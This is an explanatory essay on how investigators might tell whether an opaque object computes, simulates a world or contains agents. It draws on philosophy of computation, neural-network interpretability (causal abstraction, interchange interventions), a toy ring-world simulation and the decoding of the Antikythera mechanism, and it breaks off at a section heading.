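# How to find a simulated world, and the agents in it, inside an unknown computation

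## What would it mean to find a simulated world inside an object?

Reverse engineering means working out how a thing operates by studying the thing itself, without its plans. Engineers do it to rival products and to software whose source code they lack, and neuroscientists attempt something similar with brains. Usually the investigator knows what the thing is for, and the problem is harder when they don't. Suppose a team receives a sealed device of unknown origin. Inside it, small parts switch between two states, and some combinations of states recur while others never appear. The team comes to suspect that the device is a computer running a simulation, and that something in the simulation is pursuing a goal. Such a device is an *opaque object*, a physical or digital system whose parts people can observe or disturb but whose purpose and program they do not know.

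The team's suspicion combines three separate claims: that the object computes, that its computation simulates a world, and that some parts of that world are agents acting on the rest. An object can compute without simulating a world, and a simulated world can contain no agents.

The first claim, that the object computes, fails for a rock. A program can predict how the rock warms in the sun, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) points out that it does not follow that the rock computes. A digital thermostat does perform a simple computation when it compares a temperature reading with a setting and switches the heating on or off. But it contains no simulated world, because nothing in it would keep changing by its own rule if the reading stayed the same. A weather simulation does contain a world. It stores winds, pressures and humidities at many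 points of a grid and calculates each new set of values from the last. It contains no agents, though, because a storm moves according to the pressures around it, and treating the storm as having goals would not improve the forecast. All three claims hold, at least modestly, for a video game with computer-controlled characters. A guard patrols a corridor, turns when the player comes into view and gives chase, and an observer who knows the guard's goal and what it has seen can predict its path without reading the code.

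The thermostat is a less clean case than it looks. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that whenever a system manages to regulate something, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on sensory input. The beliefs may be trivial, and on their account the observer imposes the model from outside. So if a bare possibility of interpretation were enough, every working thermostat would contain a world of sorts. The claim about simulation has to ask for more than that. (Whether the thermostat is itself an agent in the room it heats is a different question again. The third claim concerns agents inside the computation.)

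### States, rules and maps

A system's *state* is everything about it at one moment that affects what it will do next. A pendulum's state is its position and velocity, because position alone doesn't determine which way it is swinging. A *transition rule* gives the next state from the present state and any input. An *interpretation map* assigns the physical or internal states of an object to the states of some abstract computation or world. For example, it might assign one pattern of voltages to the number 5 and another to rain over Lisbon.

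When people build a computer, they start with the map and then design hardware to fit it. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, contrast such machines with brains, cells and insect colonies, where the scientist has to infer or impose the map afterwards. In a footnote, they imagine humanity finding an alien computer along with its instruction manual. Without the manual, the computer would be an opaque object.

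Their definition of a successful map is short. Let $f$ be the physical rule and $g$ the rule of the abstract system. For each abstract state $y$, let $\varphi(y)$ be the set of physical states that stand for it, with no physical state standing for two different $y$'s. The physical system carries out the abstract one if, for every $y$ and every pair of times $t$ and $t'$,

$$f(t,t',\varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t,t',y)).$$

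If the object starts in any physical state that stands for $y$, physics must take it to a physical state that stands for whatever $y$ should become. This condition must hold for every abstract state, including those that never occurred while the object was being observed. When it holds, the object is an *implementation* of the abstract system. One object can satisfy the condition under many different maps, which is a serious problem for the claim that the object computes anything in particular.

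The formula doesn't require the abstract system to be a *world*, so a routine for sorting names satisfies it as easily as a simulated planet does. Loosely, a world is something like a set of variables that persist, affect one another by a rule of their own, and make sense without any mention of the machine underneath. No sharp line separates worlds from other computations, so we have to rely on clear cases.

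The literature has not settled on a vocabulary either. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that textbooks offer no general definition of one system simulating another, and builds one from encoders and decoders that allows the simulator to run slower. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) makes encoding and decoding steps a condition of simulation, which is hard to apply to a found object because whoever did the encoding is gone. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "simulation" for a model that only matches a system's outputs and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes. Their example of simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. The investigator of an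 opaque object needs the stronger relation, because a device that printed plausible weather reports from a stored list would have no weather in it. A *simulated world* here means a set of variables with its own transition rule, held and advanced inside a computation.

A *world model*, unlike a simulated world, is an internal stand-in for a world's state, and sometimes its rules, that a system uses to predict or act. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term lacks a precise definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, which the robot's network receives as camera images. If some simple function of the network's internal activity gives the robot's place on a floor plan, and the motor commands depend on that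 place, the floor plan is a world model. The network only has to represent the present state of the room; it need not be able to predict what would happen if the robot turned left. Good performance is not enough, because a lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything they would call a model of the game. A weather simulation whose output goes nowhere is a simulated world that nobody is using as a world model.

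An *agent* is a part of a world whose behaviour is well explained by goals and information, though definitions differ on what makes such an explanation good. An agent in a simulated world has no hardware of its own, so an investigator who opens the object may find no separate part that is the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalises this by treating the environment as one computation that also simulates the agent, so that each step of the agent's algorithm happens through the environment's state transitions.

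### The ring box

A toy device makes all this concrete. The *ring box* is sealed and has eight wires, each carrying 0 or 1. Unknown to its finders, it simulates a forager and its food on a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise. Three variables make up the world:

- $a$, the forager's position, from 0 to 7 (three bits)
- $f$, the food's position, from 0 to 7 (three bits)
- $c$, a counter, from 0 to 3 (two bits)

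That is eight bits, and $8 \times 8 \times 4 = 256$ possible states. The box advances in ticks, and every change in a tick depends on the values at its start:

- If $a = f$, the forager stays where it is and the food moves to $f + 3 + c$ (mod 8).
- If $a \neq f$, the food stays and the forager steps one cell towards it by the shorter way round, clockwise if the two ways are equally long.
- In both cases the counter goes up by one (mod 4).

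"Mod 8" means that counting wraps around, so 8 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1. Here are three ticks from one starting state. The last column is for the wires, which are explained below.

| | $a$ | $f$ | $c$ | What happened | One possible wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 1 | | 1 |
| Tick 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | The forager stepped clockwise onto the food | 1 |
| Tick 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | The food moved 3 + 2 = 5 cells, from 3 round to 0 | 0 |
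| Tick 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | The forager stepped anticlockwise (3 cells that way, 5 the other) and the counter wrapped | 0 |

Each wire carries the parity of a fixed selection of the eight bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The wire in the table combines the lowest bit of $a$, the lowest bit of $f$ and the higher bit of $c$. In matrix form this is $w = Mx$, where $x$ is the column of hidden bits, $w$ is the column of wire values, $M$ is an eight-by-eight table of 0s and 1s, and all sums are mod 2. $M$ is reversible, so the eight wires together always determine the eight bits. The finders do not know $M$, which is one of 5,348,063,769,211,699,200 reversible tables of that size. The right interpretation map undoes $M$ and then reads off $a$, $f$ and $c$.

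The ring box satisfies all three claims by construction, so it provides *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of how a system works that people can use to check an explanation. Its forager is an agent only in a very minimal sense. The description "it heads for the food by the shortest way" predicts every step the forager takes, but the forager has no world model, because the rule uses the food's actual position directly. No single wire has to correspond to the forager, since the mixing can spread its three bits across all eight wires.

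### What an investigator may do

How much anyone can learn about such a box depends on what they may do to it. The most limited option is to watch. In his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby described a biologist who puts a piece of meat near an ants' nest and then only watches what the colony does. He compared this with an engineer who feeds an unknown circuit a steady oscillation, records the output, and tries again at another frequency.

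The engineer is making *interventions*, deliberate changes to part of a system to see what follows. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, define a single intervention narrowly, as a change to the function that one node computes at one instant. They treat understanding a circuit, or having reverse engineered it, as the ability to name a smallest set of interventions that would make it behave in some other desired way. The person must do this with limited memory, so storing a copy of the whole circuit does not count. Flipping one wire of the ring box mid-run is an intervention in a looser sense, and it will usually alter several of the hidden bits at once.

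Observation is often not enough. For brains, Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings alone often fail to determine a model's parameters, so they call for targeted perturbations. *RevengeBench* uses 75 hidden game-playing programs, written by language models for five games, to measure how much better a learner reconstructs a program when it can design experiments as well as observe play.

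A full wiring diagram lists every part, every connection and what each part computes. Gurushankar and Grover call this the system's "source code". Researchers have complete maps of the connections between neurons in adult fruit fly brains, but, as *Visualizing Weights* explains, a map of which neurons connect leaves out whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Even the complete circuit of the ring box would give only the rule for the wires, and would not show the foragers or the food.

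An investigator is best off with a copy that can be restarted from any state. Without one, some experiments can be run only once. Ashby's example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes while being studied and can't be returned to its earlier state. With a restartable ring box, 256 trials of one tick each would cover every state. Trying every state is impossible for a device of 300 wires, which has more states than the observable universe has atoms.

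Trained neural networks offer all of this at once. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying these networks over studying brains. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, read every connection strength, and edit any part. He and his colleagues elsewhere can also return to exactly the same network the next day. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access to an AI system: black-box access (sending queries and seeing outputs), white-box access to the inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access to documents about how developers built the system, which don't exist for an opaque object.

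### Known worlds and undescribed ones

An investigator's position depends both on their access and on whether they already have a description of the world they are looking for. Researchers who suspect that a network trained on records of Othello games represents the board can write down the true board at every move and look for a simple function from the network's activity to that board. They know what success would look like. But they learn little from failure, because the object may simulate a different world, as when someone searches for a chessboard in a device that simulates tides.

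The finders of the ring box can't compare it with a labelled record, because they have never heard of the forager. *unsupervised agent discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong, poses this problem for raw data from a simulated society such as Smallville, a small virtual town of computer-controlled characters. Anyone can tell what the characters are doing if the variables are labelled, but if the data is only columns of numbers, the first task is to recover the mapping to the concepts behind the simulation. The post concedes that this may not be feasible and then sets it aside. It also warns that whoever names a variable "player1_position" has already decided which things are agents, and that human intuition is prone to see agents where there are none.

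In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, a civilisation discovers a world and its inhabitants by observation alone. Stars flicker in a pattern of bits, and over decades the civilisation works out that the bits are pictures of a five-dimensional space, then the physics of that space, and much later that some of the objects in it are beings making signs. The story is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its author thinks possible. In a real contest with a similar puzzle, the organiser published a file of numbers generated by a hidden rule, which took in pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ and wrote out $xy+1$, $x-y$ and $y-x$. The organiser allowed two weeks, but according to *alien message contest solution*, readers found the full rule in two days, though they didn't have to find any inhabitants. The organiser judged the puzzle too easy because the file used a standard encoding of numbers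 and contained the system's entire run. Both reasons matter to anyone studying a real device, who might get only a few measurements from a much larger system.

### Why people ask

No single paper founded this subject. The closest thing to a founding statement is what Wolpert and Korbel call their central question, which is to find the set of all systems that a given system emulates. This covers all of the first claim but doesn't distinguish worlds and agents from the other emulated systems. The rest of the work developed separately in philosophy, cybernetics, neuroscience and machine learning, among people most of whom were studying a particular object.

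The object is now often a trained neural network. Its makers can see every number in it but still can't read off what it does. *Visualizing Weights* compares this to having a large program only in compiled form. Whether the network tracks the world behind its data is relevant to whether it will perform as well in situations unlike its tests. With brains, the motive is often medical. Gurushankar and Grover are interested in implants for addiction and depression, where a surgeon must decide which part of a circuit to alter and when. Archaeologists face a similar problem when they study corroded machinery whose makers left no manual.

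There is also a moral reason to look, because a computation that can contain agents might contain minds, and people could create, copy or delete them without noticing. Yudkowsky raises this worry in passing about an idealised method of prediction that would run every possible program. Taken literally, he writes, it would create infinitely many sentient beings "trapped inside the computations". Olah thinks it is worth asking whether neural networks themselves deserve moral concern at some point. Finding an agent would not answer that question, since the ring box's forager meets a thin definition of agency and hardly anyone would suppose that it feels hunger. But people have to find a being inside a machine before they can ask whether it has experiences.

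## How can we tell that an object computes one thing rather than anything at all?

An object implements a computation when some interpretation map assigns its physical states to the computation's states, and those states follow the computation's rules as the object changes. Philosophers call the barest version of this idea the simple mapping account. *Computation in Context* (2024) points out that the account is attractive because it needs only the familiar notion of a structure-preserving map and suits many kinds of computer. But if people may choose the map freely, almost any object counts as implementing almost any computation, so the finders of a sealed device would learn nothing from being told that it computes.

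### The rock and the traffic light

Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument for this conclusion in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers went through it step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) before rejecting it. The argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite list of states and a table of which state follows which.

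Putnam assumes that a rock's complete physical state is never the same twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps disturbing it. Let $s_1$ be the collection of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute after 12:00, $s_2$ the collection for the second, and so on to $s_7$. For an automaton that alternates between states A and B, let A mean "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and let B mean "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$". Under this map the rock goes through ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, because no physical state recurs and so none ever needs two different labels. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition* (2012).

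Suppose a finder tries the same trick on the ring box. She watches the run that starts with the forager at 2, the food at 3 and the counter at 1, and she wants the box to be a traffic light that goes green, amber, red and back to green. She labels the first wire pattern green, the next amber, the next red, and so on. The run passes through 33 different patterns before any recurs, so her labels fit the first 33 readings. At tick 33 the pattern from tick 1 comes back. She has already labelled it amber, but the light should now be green. Even before that, she had labels for only 33 of the 256 patterns and no prediction for the other 223.

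A better labelling would not have helped her. Every run of the ring box ends in a loop of 32 ticks, and 32 is not a multiple of 3, so no map from wire patterns to three colours stays correct for long. A light with four phases fits from all 256 patterns, because the hidden counter repeats a cycle of four whatever the forager is doing. The finder chose the name "traffic light", but the cycle of four is a property of the box.

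### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objected that Putnam had matched only a *trace*, the sequence of states on one occasion. To implement an automaton, the rock would have to move from A to B reliably, even if a lorry had driven past at 12:03. It would also have to match every line of the automaton's table, including lines that were not used that day. The definition of implementation in the previous section already requires this, since it covers every abstract state.

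Part of the dispute is about consciousness. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) makes the weaker claim that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of a program's run. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that if computational structure alone produced consciousness, rocks and clouds would have it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that changing a variable in the mind a rock supposedly runs would not correspond to any lawful change in the rock. However this dispute is resolved, a trace alone is not enough to predict what a device will do tomorrow.

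Chalmers then showed that his own condition is too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which is a part that reliably passes through an endless series of different states, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Such an object implements *every* automaton without input, counterfactuals included. The clock's states stand for the automaton's successive steps, and each dial setting provides another starting point, to cover states that the main run never reaches. The ring box's wires contain no such clock, because their patterns repeat, but the box may have a battery that runs down. If the finder labels successive levels of charge green, amber and red in turn, the battery implements her three-colour light, and the light behaves correctly from any level until the battery is flat.

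Automata with inputs are harder to fake because their next state has to depend on the input. But an object can still fake any automaton with the same outward behaviour if it has a dial and a part that records all its inputs. In Chalmers's example, two machines always output zero, but one does nothing else while the other first works out whether each number it receives is prime. If the idle machine keeps a record of its inputs, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and an observer can label that state with whatever the prime-tester would have been doing at that point.

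Chalmers's remedy was to describe computations as *combinatorial state automata*, in which the state is a list of separate components, each with its own rule for how it depends on the others. He required each component to correspond to a distinct physical region, and the regions to affect one another as the rules specify. Few objects have such regions, so these requirements exclude the rock and the idle machine.

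Requiring each component to have its own region may also exclude the ring box. Its world has three components, and the mixing table $M$ need not give any of them its own wires. If it doesn't, the box implements a rule for eight wires but no forager, even though its makers built it to run the forager's world. Chalmers noted that there were alternatives to this requirement. He also declined to rule out "unnatural" groupings of physical states, because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural ones. That leaves open which ways of dividing up an object are allowed, and most of the later argument is about this.

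### What later accounts ask an investigator to check

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process its states by a rule that does not depend on what the states are made of. To apply this account, an investigator would have to take the object apart, find out what each part contributes, and establish what the whole is for. The last step is the hardest for an object of unknown origin. Piccinini means the account to exclude hurricanes, planetary systems and digestion, but Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, argues that a digestive system also has a respectable mechanistic description. Zenil's own test is whether people can program the object. They start it in many different conditions, compress the record of each run with ordinary compression software, and see how much the result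 varies. The test is easy to run without opening the object, but it measures how responsive the object is, not which computation it performs.

On representational accounts, whether an object computes depends on what its states stand for. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, counts something as a computer if it manipulates representations through a mechanism that is sensitive only to the properties that do the representing. In a circuit where five volts stands for 1, changing the voltage is part of a computation and painting the wire red isn't. We can test for this sensitivity in the laboratory by warming a wire of the ring box without altering its voltage. The next pattern should be the same. But it isn't obvious that the ring box's bits represent anything, since there is no real forager for them to be about. If they don't, the ring box is like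 lifts and light switches, which Maley says implement automata without being computers because their states represent nothing.

Dominic Horsman and colleagues start from how a device is used. *When does a physical system compute?* gives the example of adding 01 and 10. Someone encodes the two numbers as voltages, lets the device run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. This counts as computing only if the user has good reason to trust the answer without working it out separately. For this reason, *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) includes a good, valid theory of the device in its definition of a computer. For a found object, this means testing the proposed map on cases where the answer is known independently before relying on it elsewhere.

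Dehghani (July 2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, objects that this approach puts no restriction on what may represent what, and so does not rule out Putnam's rock. His own criterion has three parts. First, physical states with the same label must always lead to states that share a label, which is essentially Wolpert and Korbel's condition. Second, the regions with different labels must be further apart than twice the measurement uncertainty, and the transitions between them must survive noise. Third, for the computation to be autonomous, some state inside the object must select the next operation.

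Dehghani's test case is an experiment in which an oil droplet bounces on a vibrating bath. Each bounce leaves ripples that steer the droplet, so the bath holds a fading memory of where the droplet has been. If the experimenters shift the timing of the bounce by half a cycle, the droplet retraces its path, erasing the ripples along the way. Dehghani grants that the system writes, stores, reads and erases information. He denies that it is an autonomous computer, because people outside the bath decide when to erase, and nobody has shown that the system has a set of well-separated states with a stable table of transitions. The ring box meets both conditions, since its own wires determine whether the next tick moves the food or the forager.

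The separation requirement also rules out the battery, because neighbouring levels of charge touch, but it doesn't rule out a mechanical counter that goes up by one at every tick. Dehghani himself notes that a two-state switch that flips for ever satisfies the closure condition. None of these accounts guarantees that an object computes only one thing. Shagrir argued that theories built to block Putnam's conclusion still allow one physical system to implement several automata at once.

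### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks met the problem again from a different direction. They want to say that a trained network carries out some simple algorithm, and many of them state the claim in terms of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two match up. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*,

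$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the low-level system, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the system, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates states of the system into states of the algorithm. Applying $i$ to the system and then translating the outcome with $\tau$ must give the same result as applying $\omega(i)$ to the algorithm.

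Their running example is a task from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. An obvious algorithm uses variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ for whether the objects in the first and second pairs match, and outputs "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

Suppose a small hand-built network has inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, and two of its units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. If the first two inputs are equal, both units are 0. Otherwise exactly one of them is positive. So the map can match $B_1$ to whether these two units are equal. On the input 5, 5, 2, 7, the first pair match and the second don't, so the answer is "no". We then run the network on another input that begins 1, 4, which sets the two units to 0 and 3, and copy those values into the first run. This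 corresponds to switching $B_1$ to "different" in the algorithm. Both pairs now differ, so the output should change to "yes". Researchers call such a swap an *interchange intervention*, and they score a map by how often the network's output matches the algorithm's after a swap.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable of an algorithm in its own set of neurons. In a network that had learned this task by itself, no set of neurons corresponded to $B_1$, but a rotation revealed it. Each coordinate after the rotation is a weighted sum of neurons, much as each hidden bit of the ring box is a parity of several wires. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation in two steps. The investigator first translates the system into new variables, then groups those to form the algorithm's variables. Under this definition, a system can implement the forager even though the forager has no region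 of its own. But whether a system implements an algorithm then depends on which translations are permitted, and especially on how large that class is.

### Any network, any algorithm

If the class of allowed maps contains every reversible function, the definition is empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with such maps, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that performs the task, for interventions that copy values between runs. They assume that there are at most countably many inputs, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that, for every output, each layer has some possible activity that would produce it. Their most important assumption is that no layer loses information, so every input produces a distinct pattern of activity. This pattern is very nearly Chalmers's record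 of inputs. When every history leaves a distinct pattern, a sufficiently complicated map can assign any sequence of computational states to each history.

The experiments found alignment even in networks that couldn't do the task, which goes beyond what the theorem showed. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one inner variable, which took one of two values depending on the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size while their weights were still random. The largest model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage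 of training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

The flexible maps scored well on held-out sentences, which is the usual check for overfitting, but their scores collapsed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names. One algorithm for the pairs task stayed at about 50 percent under every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The suggested explanation is that the maps had limited capacity, so training can fail to find a map that exists in theory.

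Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the definition. They argue that any such map lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms, and that it's hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer for one fixed behaviour of one fixed system. But people nearly always want to know about cases they haven't observed. Consider a circuit for the pairs task that works out whether the first pair match, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without separately working out whether the second pair match. A reversible translation still recovers $B_2$ by comparing the first result with the final answer, but to set $B_1$ by hand, the investigator has to override one part of the circuit and rewire another. Few people would call this the same algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues attribute that reluctance to a sense of what makes a good explanation. For example,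 a child who really has a general idea of sameness should cope when the faces are replaced by arrows, and an explanation in terms of $B_2$ is a good one if it predicts that she will.

I think the informative claim is that a particular map from the box's states to the computation's states keeps working in cases nobody has tried. The drawback is that "the box computes this" becomes true too easily to be interesting.

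### Several explanations that all fit

Even strict tests on tiny networks leave many possible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "either, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation.

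They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they started from the network, looked for parts that could perform the whole task alone, and found 85. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each part's neurons as logic gates. Second, they started from only two candidate algorithms, searched for places in the network that passed every interchange intervention, and found 159, with perfect matches for both algorithms. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 percent did by the second.

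Preferring the simplest explanation didn't help much, because it never singled one out. The number of explanations did fall as the network had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. That is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for a simulated world, since a rule that governs hundreds of states constrains the explanation more than a single gate with four possible inputs does. But this extrapolates from very small networks.

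### Choosing a map

The ring box has its own false explanation, which is hard to rule out. Every run ends in one of two loops. Of the 256 states, 64 lead to the first loop and the other 192 lead to the second, and no run moves between these two groups of states. The false map is the same as the correct one, except that it adds one to the positions of both the forager and the food in the 64 states that lead to the first loop. Because the world's rule is the same at every position on the ring, the false map satisfies the definition of implementation in every state. It also passes every intervention that an investigator uses it to carry out.

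We can tell the correct map from the lopsided one by how much work it takes to flip a hidden bit. Under the correct map, flipping a given bit always means flipping the same set of wires. Under the lopsided one, the set depends on which loop the box is heading for, so the investigator has to work it out each time. The correct map also makes more predictions that could fail. Because it consists of parities, its readings for eight suitable patterns determine its readings for the other 248, any of which could turn out wrong. A table that assigns labels freely can fit every observation, but it predicts nothing about patterns that haven't been observed.

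A sensible approach starts with the simplest maps, fits them on part of the data, and then freezes them. Only interventions that were not used in the fitting count as tests, and they should differ in kind from those that were. For example, if the fitting used sentences about certain people, the tests should use new names, not just new sentences about the same people. It also helps to run the whole procedure on a control, such as the same network with random weights, because if the control scores as well, the map is doing the computing rather than the network.

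Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how simple a map must be, and recommend deciding case by case. Researchers had argued earlier over the same question about probes, the small models that read a variable from a network's activity, and never settled it. Linear maps are a reasonable place to start, but some small recurrent networks store sequences in ways that no linear map can read, and an encrypted simulation would be unreadable to simple maps by design. An investigator may have to allow more complicated maps, and each time she does, she needs harder tests.

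## How was a model of the sky found inside the Antikythera mechanism?

The Antikythera mechanism is a hand-cranked Greek device of bronze gears, built around the second century BC, that showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. It sank with a Roman ship in the following century, and its surviving fragments are too corroded to turn. Researchers therefore couldn't change one part and see what happened to another. They had to infer what the device computed from the shapes of its parts.

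### From a lump of bronze to a gear diagram

Sponge divers found the wreck off the island of Antikythera in 1900, and by 1901 they had raised a calcified lump about the size of a phone book. Tony Freeth, a mathematician who later led much of the research, recounts in Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer* that the lump broke apart some months later, exposing gearwheels with teeth a millimetre and a half long. Until then, historians had thought that the ancients used gears only for crude mechanical work. Around 1905 the philologist Albert Rehm recognised the device as an astronomical calculator. He also guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that the five turns of one dial represented the five planets known in antiquity.

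Most of the gears were hidden inside the fragments. Charalambos Karakalos, a radiologist, took the first X-rays. In 1974 the historian Derek de Solla Price published tooth counts for 27 gears and a plan of how they connected, based on those X-rays. But the gears overlapped in the X-rays, and three-dimensional images by Michael Wright and Allan Bromley later showed that Price's plan couldn't be right.

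In 2005 Freeth's group brought an eight-ton X-ray machine to the museum in Athens. It produced images of thin slices through each fragment, so the researchers could look at one layer of gears at a time, much as others have imaged the layers of microchips. A second team photographed the surfaces under light from many angles, which made worn lettering readable. The 82 fragments contained 30 gears. *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues, 2006) presented a new gear diagram that used all but one of the surviving gears and assumed five lost ones.

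### How tooth counts became astronomy

When a gear with 64 teeth drives a gear with 38, the second makes 64/38 turns for each turn of the first. Gears fixed to the same axle turn together, so the ratios along a chain multiply. In the mechanism, one turn of the 64-tooth gear stood for a year. The chain from there towards the Moon pointer gives

$$\frac{64}{38}\times\frac{48}{24}\times\frac{127}{32}=\frac{390{,}144}{29{,}184}=\frac{254}{19}\approx 13.368.$$

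The Moon pointer therefore went round the zodiac 254 times in 19 years, very nearly matching the Moon itself. e-MATH's *The Antikythera Mechanism I* puts the error at one part in 86,000. In that time the Sun goes round 19 times, so the Moon overtakes it 254 − 19 = 235 times, and each overtaking is a new moon. This 19-year period is the Metonic cycle, after which the phases of the Moon fall on the same dates again. Price noticed the connection when he saw that 127 is half of 254, according to Astronomy's *Dissecting an ancient computer*. e-MATH later withdrew its columns on the mechanism, explaining in *The Antikythera Mechanism II* that much of Price's detailed analysis had proved wrong, but the ratio of 254 to 19 is still part of the accepted model.

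Two large dials on the back showed longer cycles. The upper one is a spiral of five turns with 235 divisions, one for each month of the 19 years. The lower one has four turns and 223 divisions, one for each lunar month of the Saros, the period after which similar eclipses recur. The table gives the chains in the 2006 reconstruction.

| Pointer | Gear ratios | Turns per year | Lost gear in the chain |
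|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (average speed) | 64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 | 254/19 | None |
| Upper back dial | 64/38 × 53/96 × 15/53 | 5/19 | The final 53 |
| Lower back dial | 64/38 × 53/96 × 27/223 × 188/53 × 30/54 | 940/4,237 | The 27 |

The last fraction can be derived from the fact that 19 years contain 235 lunar months. At that rate, 223 months last 4,237/235 years, so four turns in that time is 940/4,237 of a turn per year.

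### Could the numbers be a coincidence?

One matching ratio is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Most of the gears are damaged, so many tooth counts are estimates, and an investigator who knows the ratio she wants may choose counts that produce it. Suppose a meaningless chain of gears gives a random ratio from 1 to 100, as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, and so on for each doubling. It would match one particular ratio in the sky to within one part in 86,000 about once in 200,000 tries. But if the investigator can change each of six counts by up to one tooth either way, she has 729 chains to choose from. If she would also accept a match to any of 20 known cycles, the chance of at least one match rises to about 7 percent.

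The better argument is that the Metonic and Saros cycles together account for the tooth count of every surviving gear but one, as Freeth, Jones and colleagues (2008) noted in *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism*. The mechanism has gears of 53, 127 and 223 teeth. These are prime numbers, which are awkward to mark out on a wheel, so a maker would need a reason to use them. The 127 is half the Moon's 254 circuits, and the 223 comes from the Saros, or eclipse, cycle. A gear of 188 teeth supplies the factor 47, which 235 also contains.

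Some of these counts depended on what the investigators expected to find. Freeth estimated that the lower dial had between 220 and 225 divisions, and chose 223 because he knew about the Saros. He then looked for a gear with 223 teeth to drive the dial. Karakalos had counted 222 teeth on the largest gear at the back, but Wright had already revised this to 223, and the astronomer Mike Edmunds confirmed the revision.

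The inscriptions provided evidence independent of the gear-tooth counts. Price and Wright had already proposed that the upper dial showed 235 months when the new scans revealed the words "spiral divided into 235 sections" on the back door, along with the number 223. On the lower dial, the scans showed symbols containing the Greek letters sigma (for *selene*, the Moon) and eta (for *helios*, the Sun), spaced one, five and six months apart, as eclipses can be. Freeth and colleagues compared 16 of these symbols with the eclipses of 400 to 1 BC and found 121 possible starting dates from which the sequence matched exactly. These matches support the interpretation that the symbols mark eclipses, but they do not determine the date of the device.

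The makers engraved part of the interpretation map on the mechanism. The scales carry the names of months and signs of the zodiac, so nobody had to guess what a position on them stood for.

### The pin and the slot

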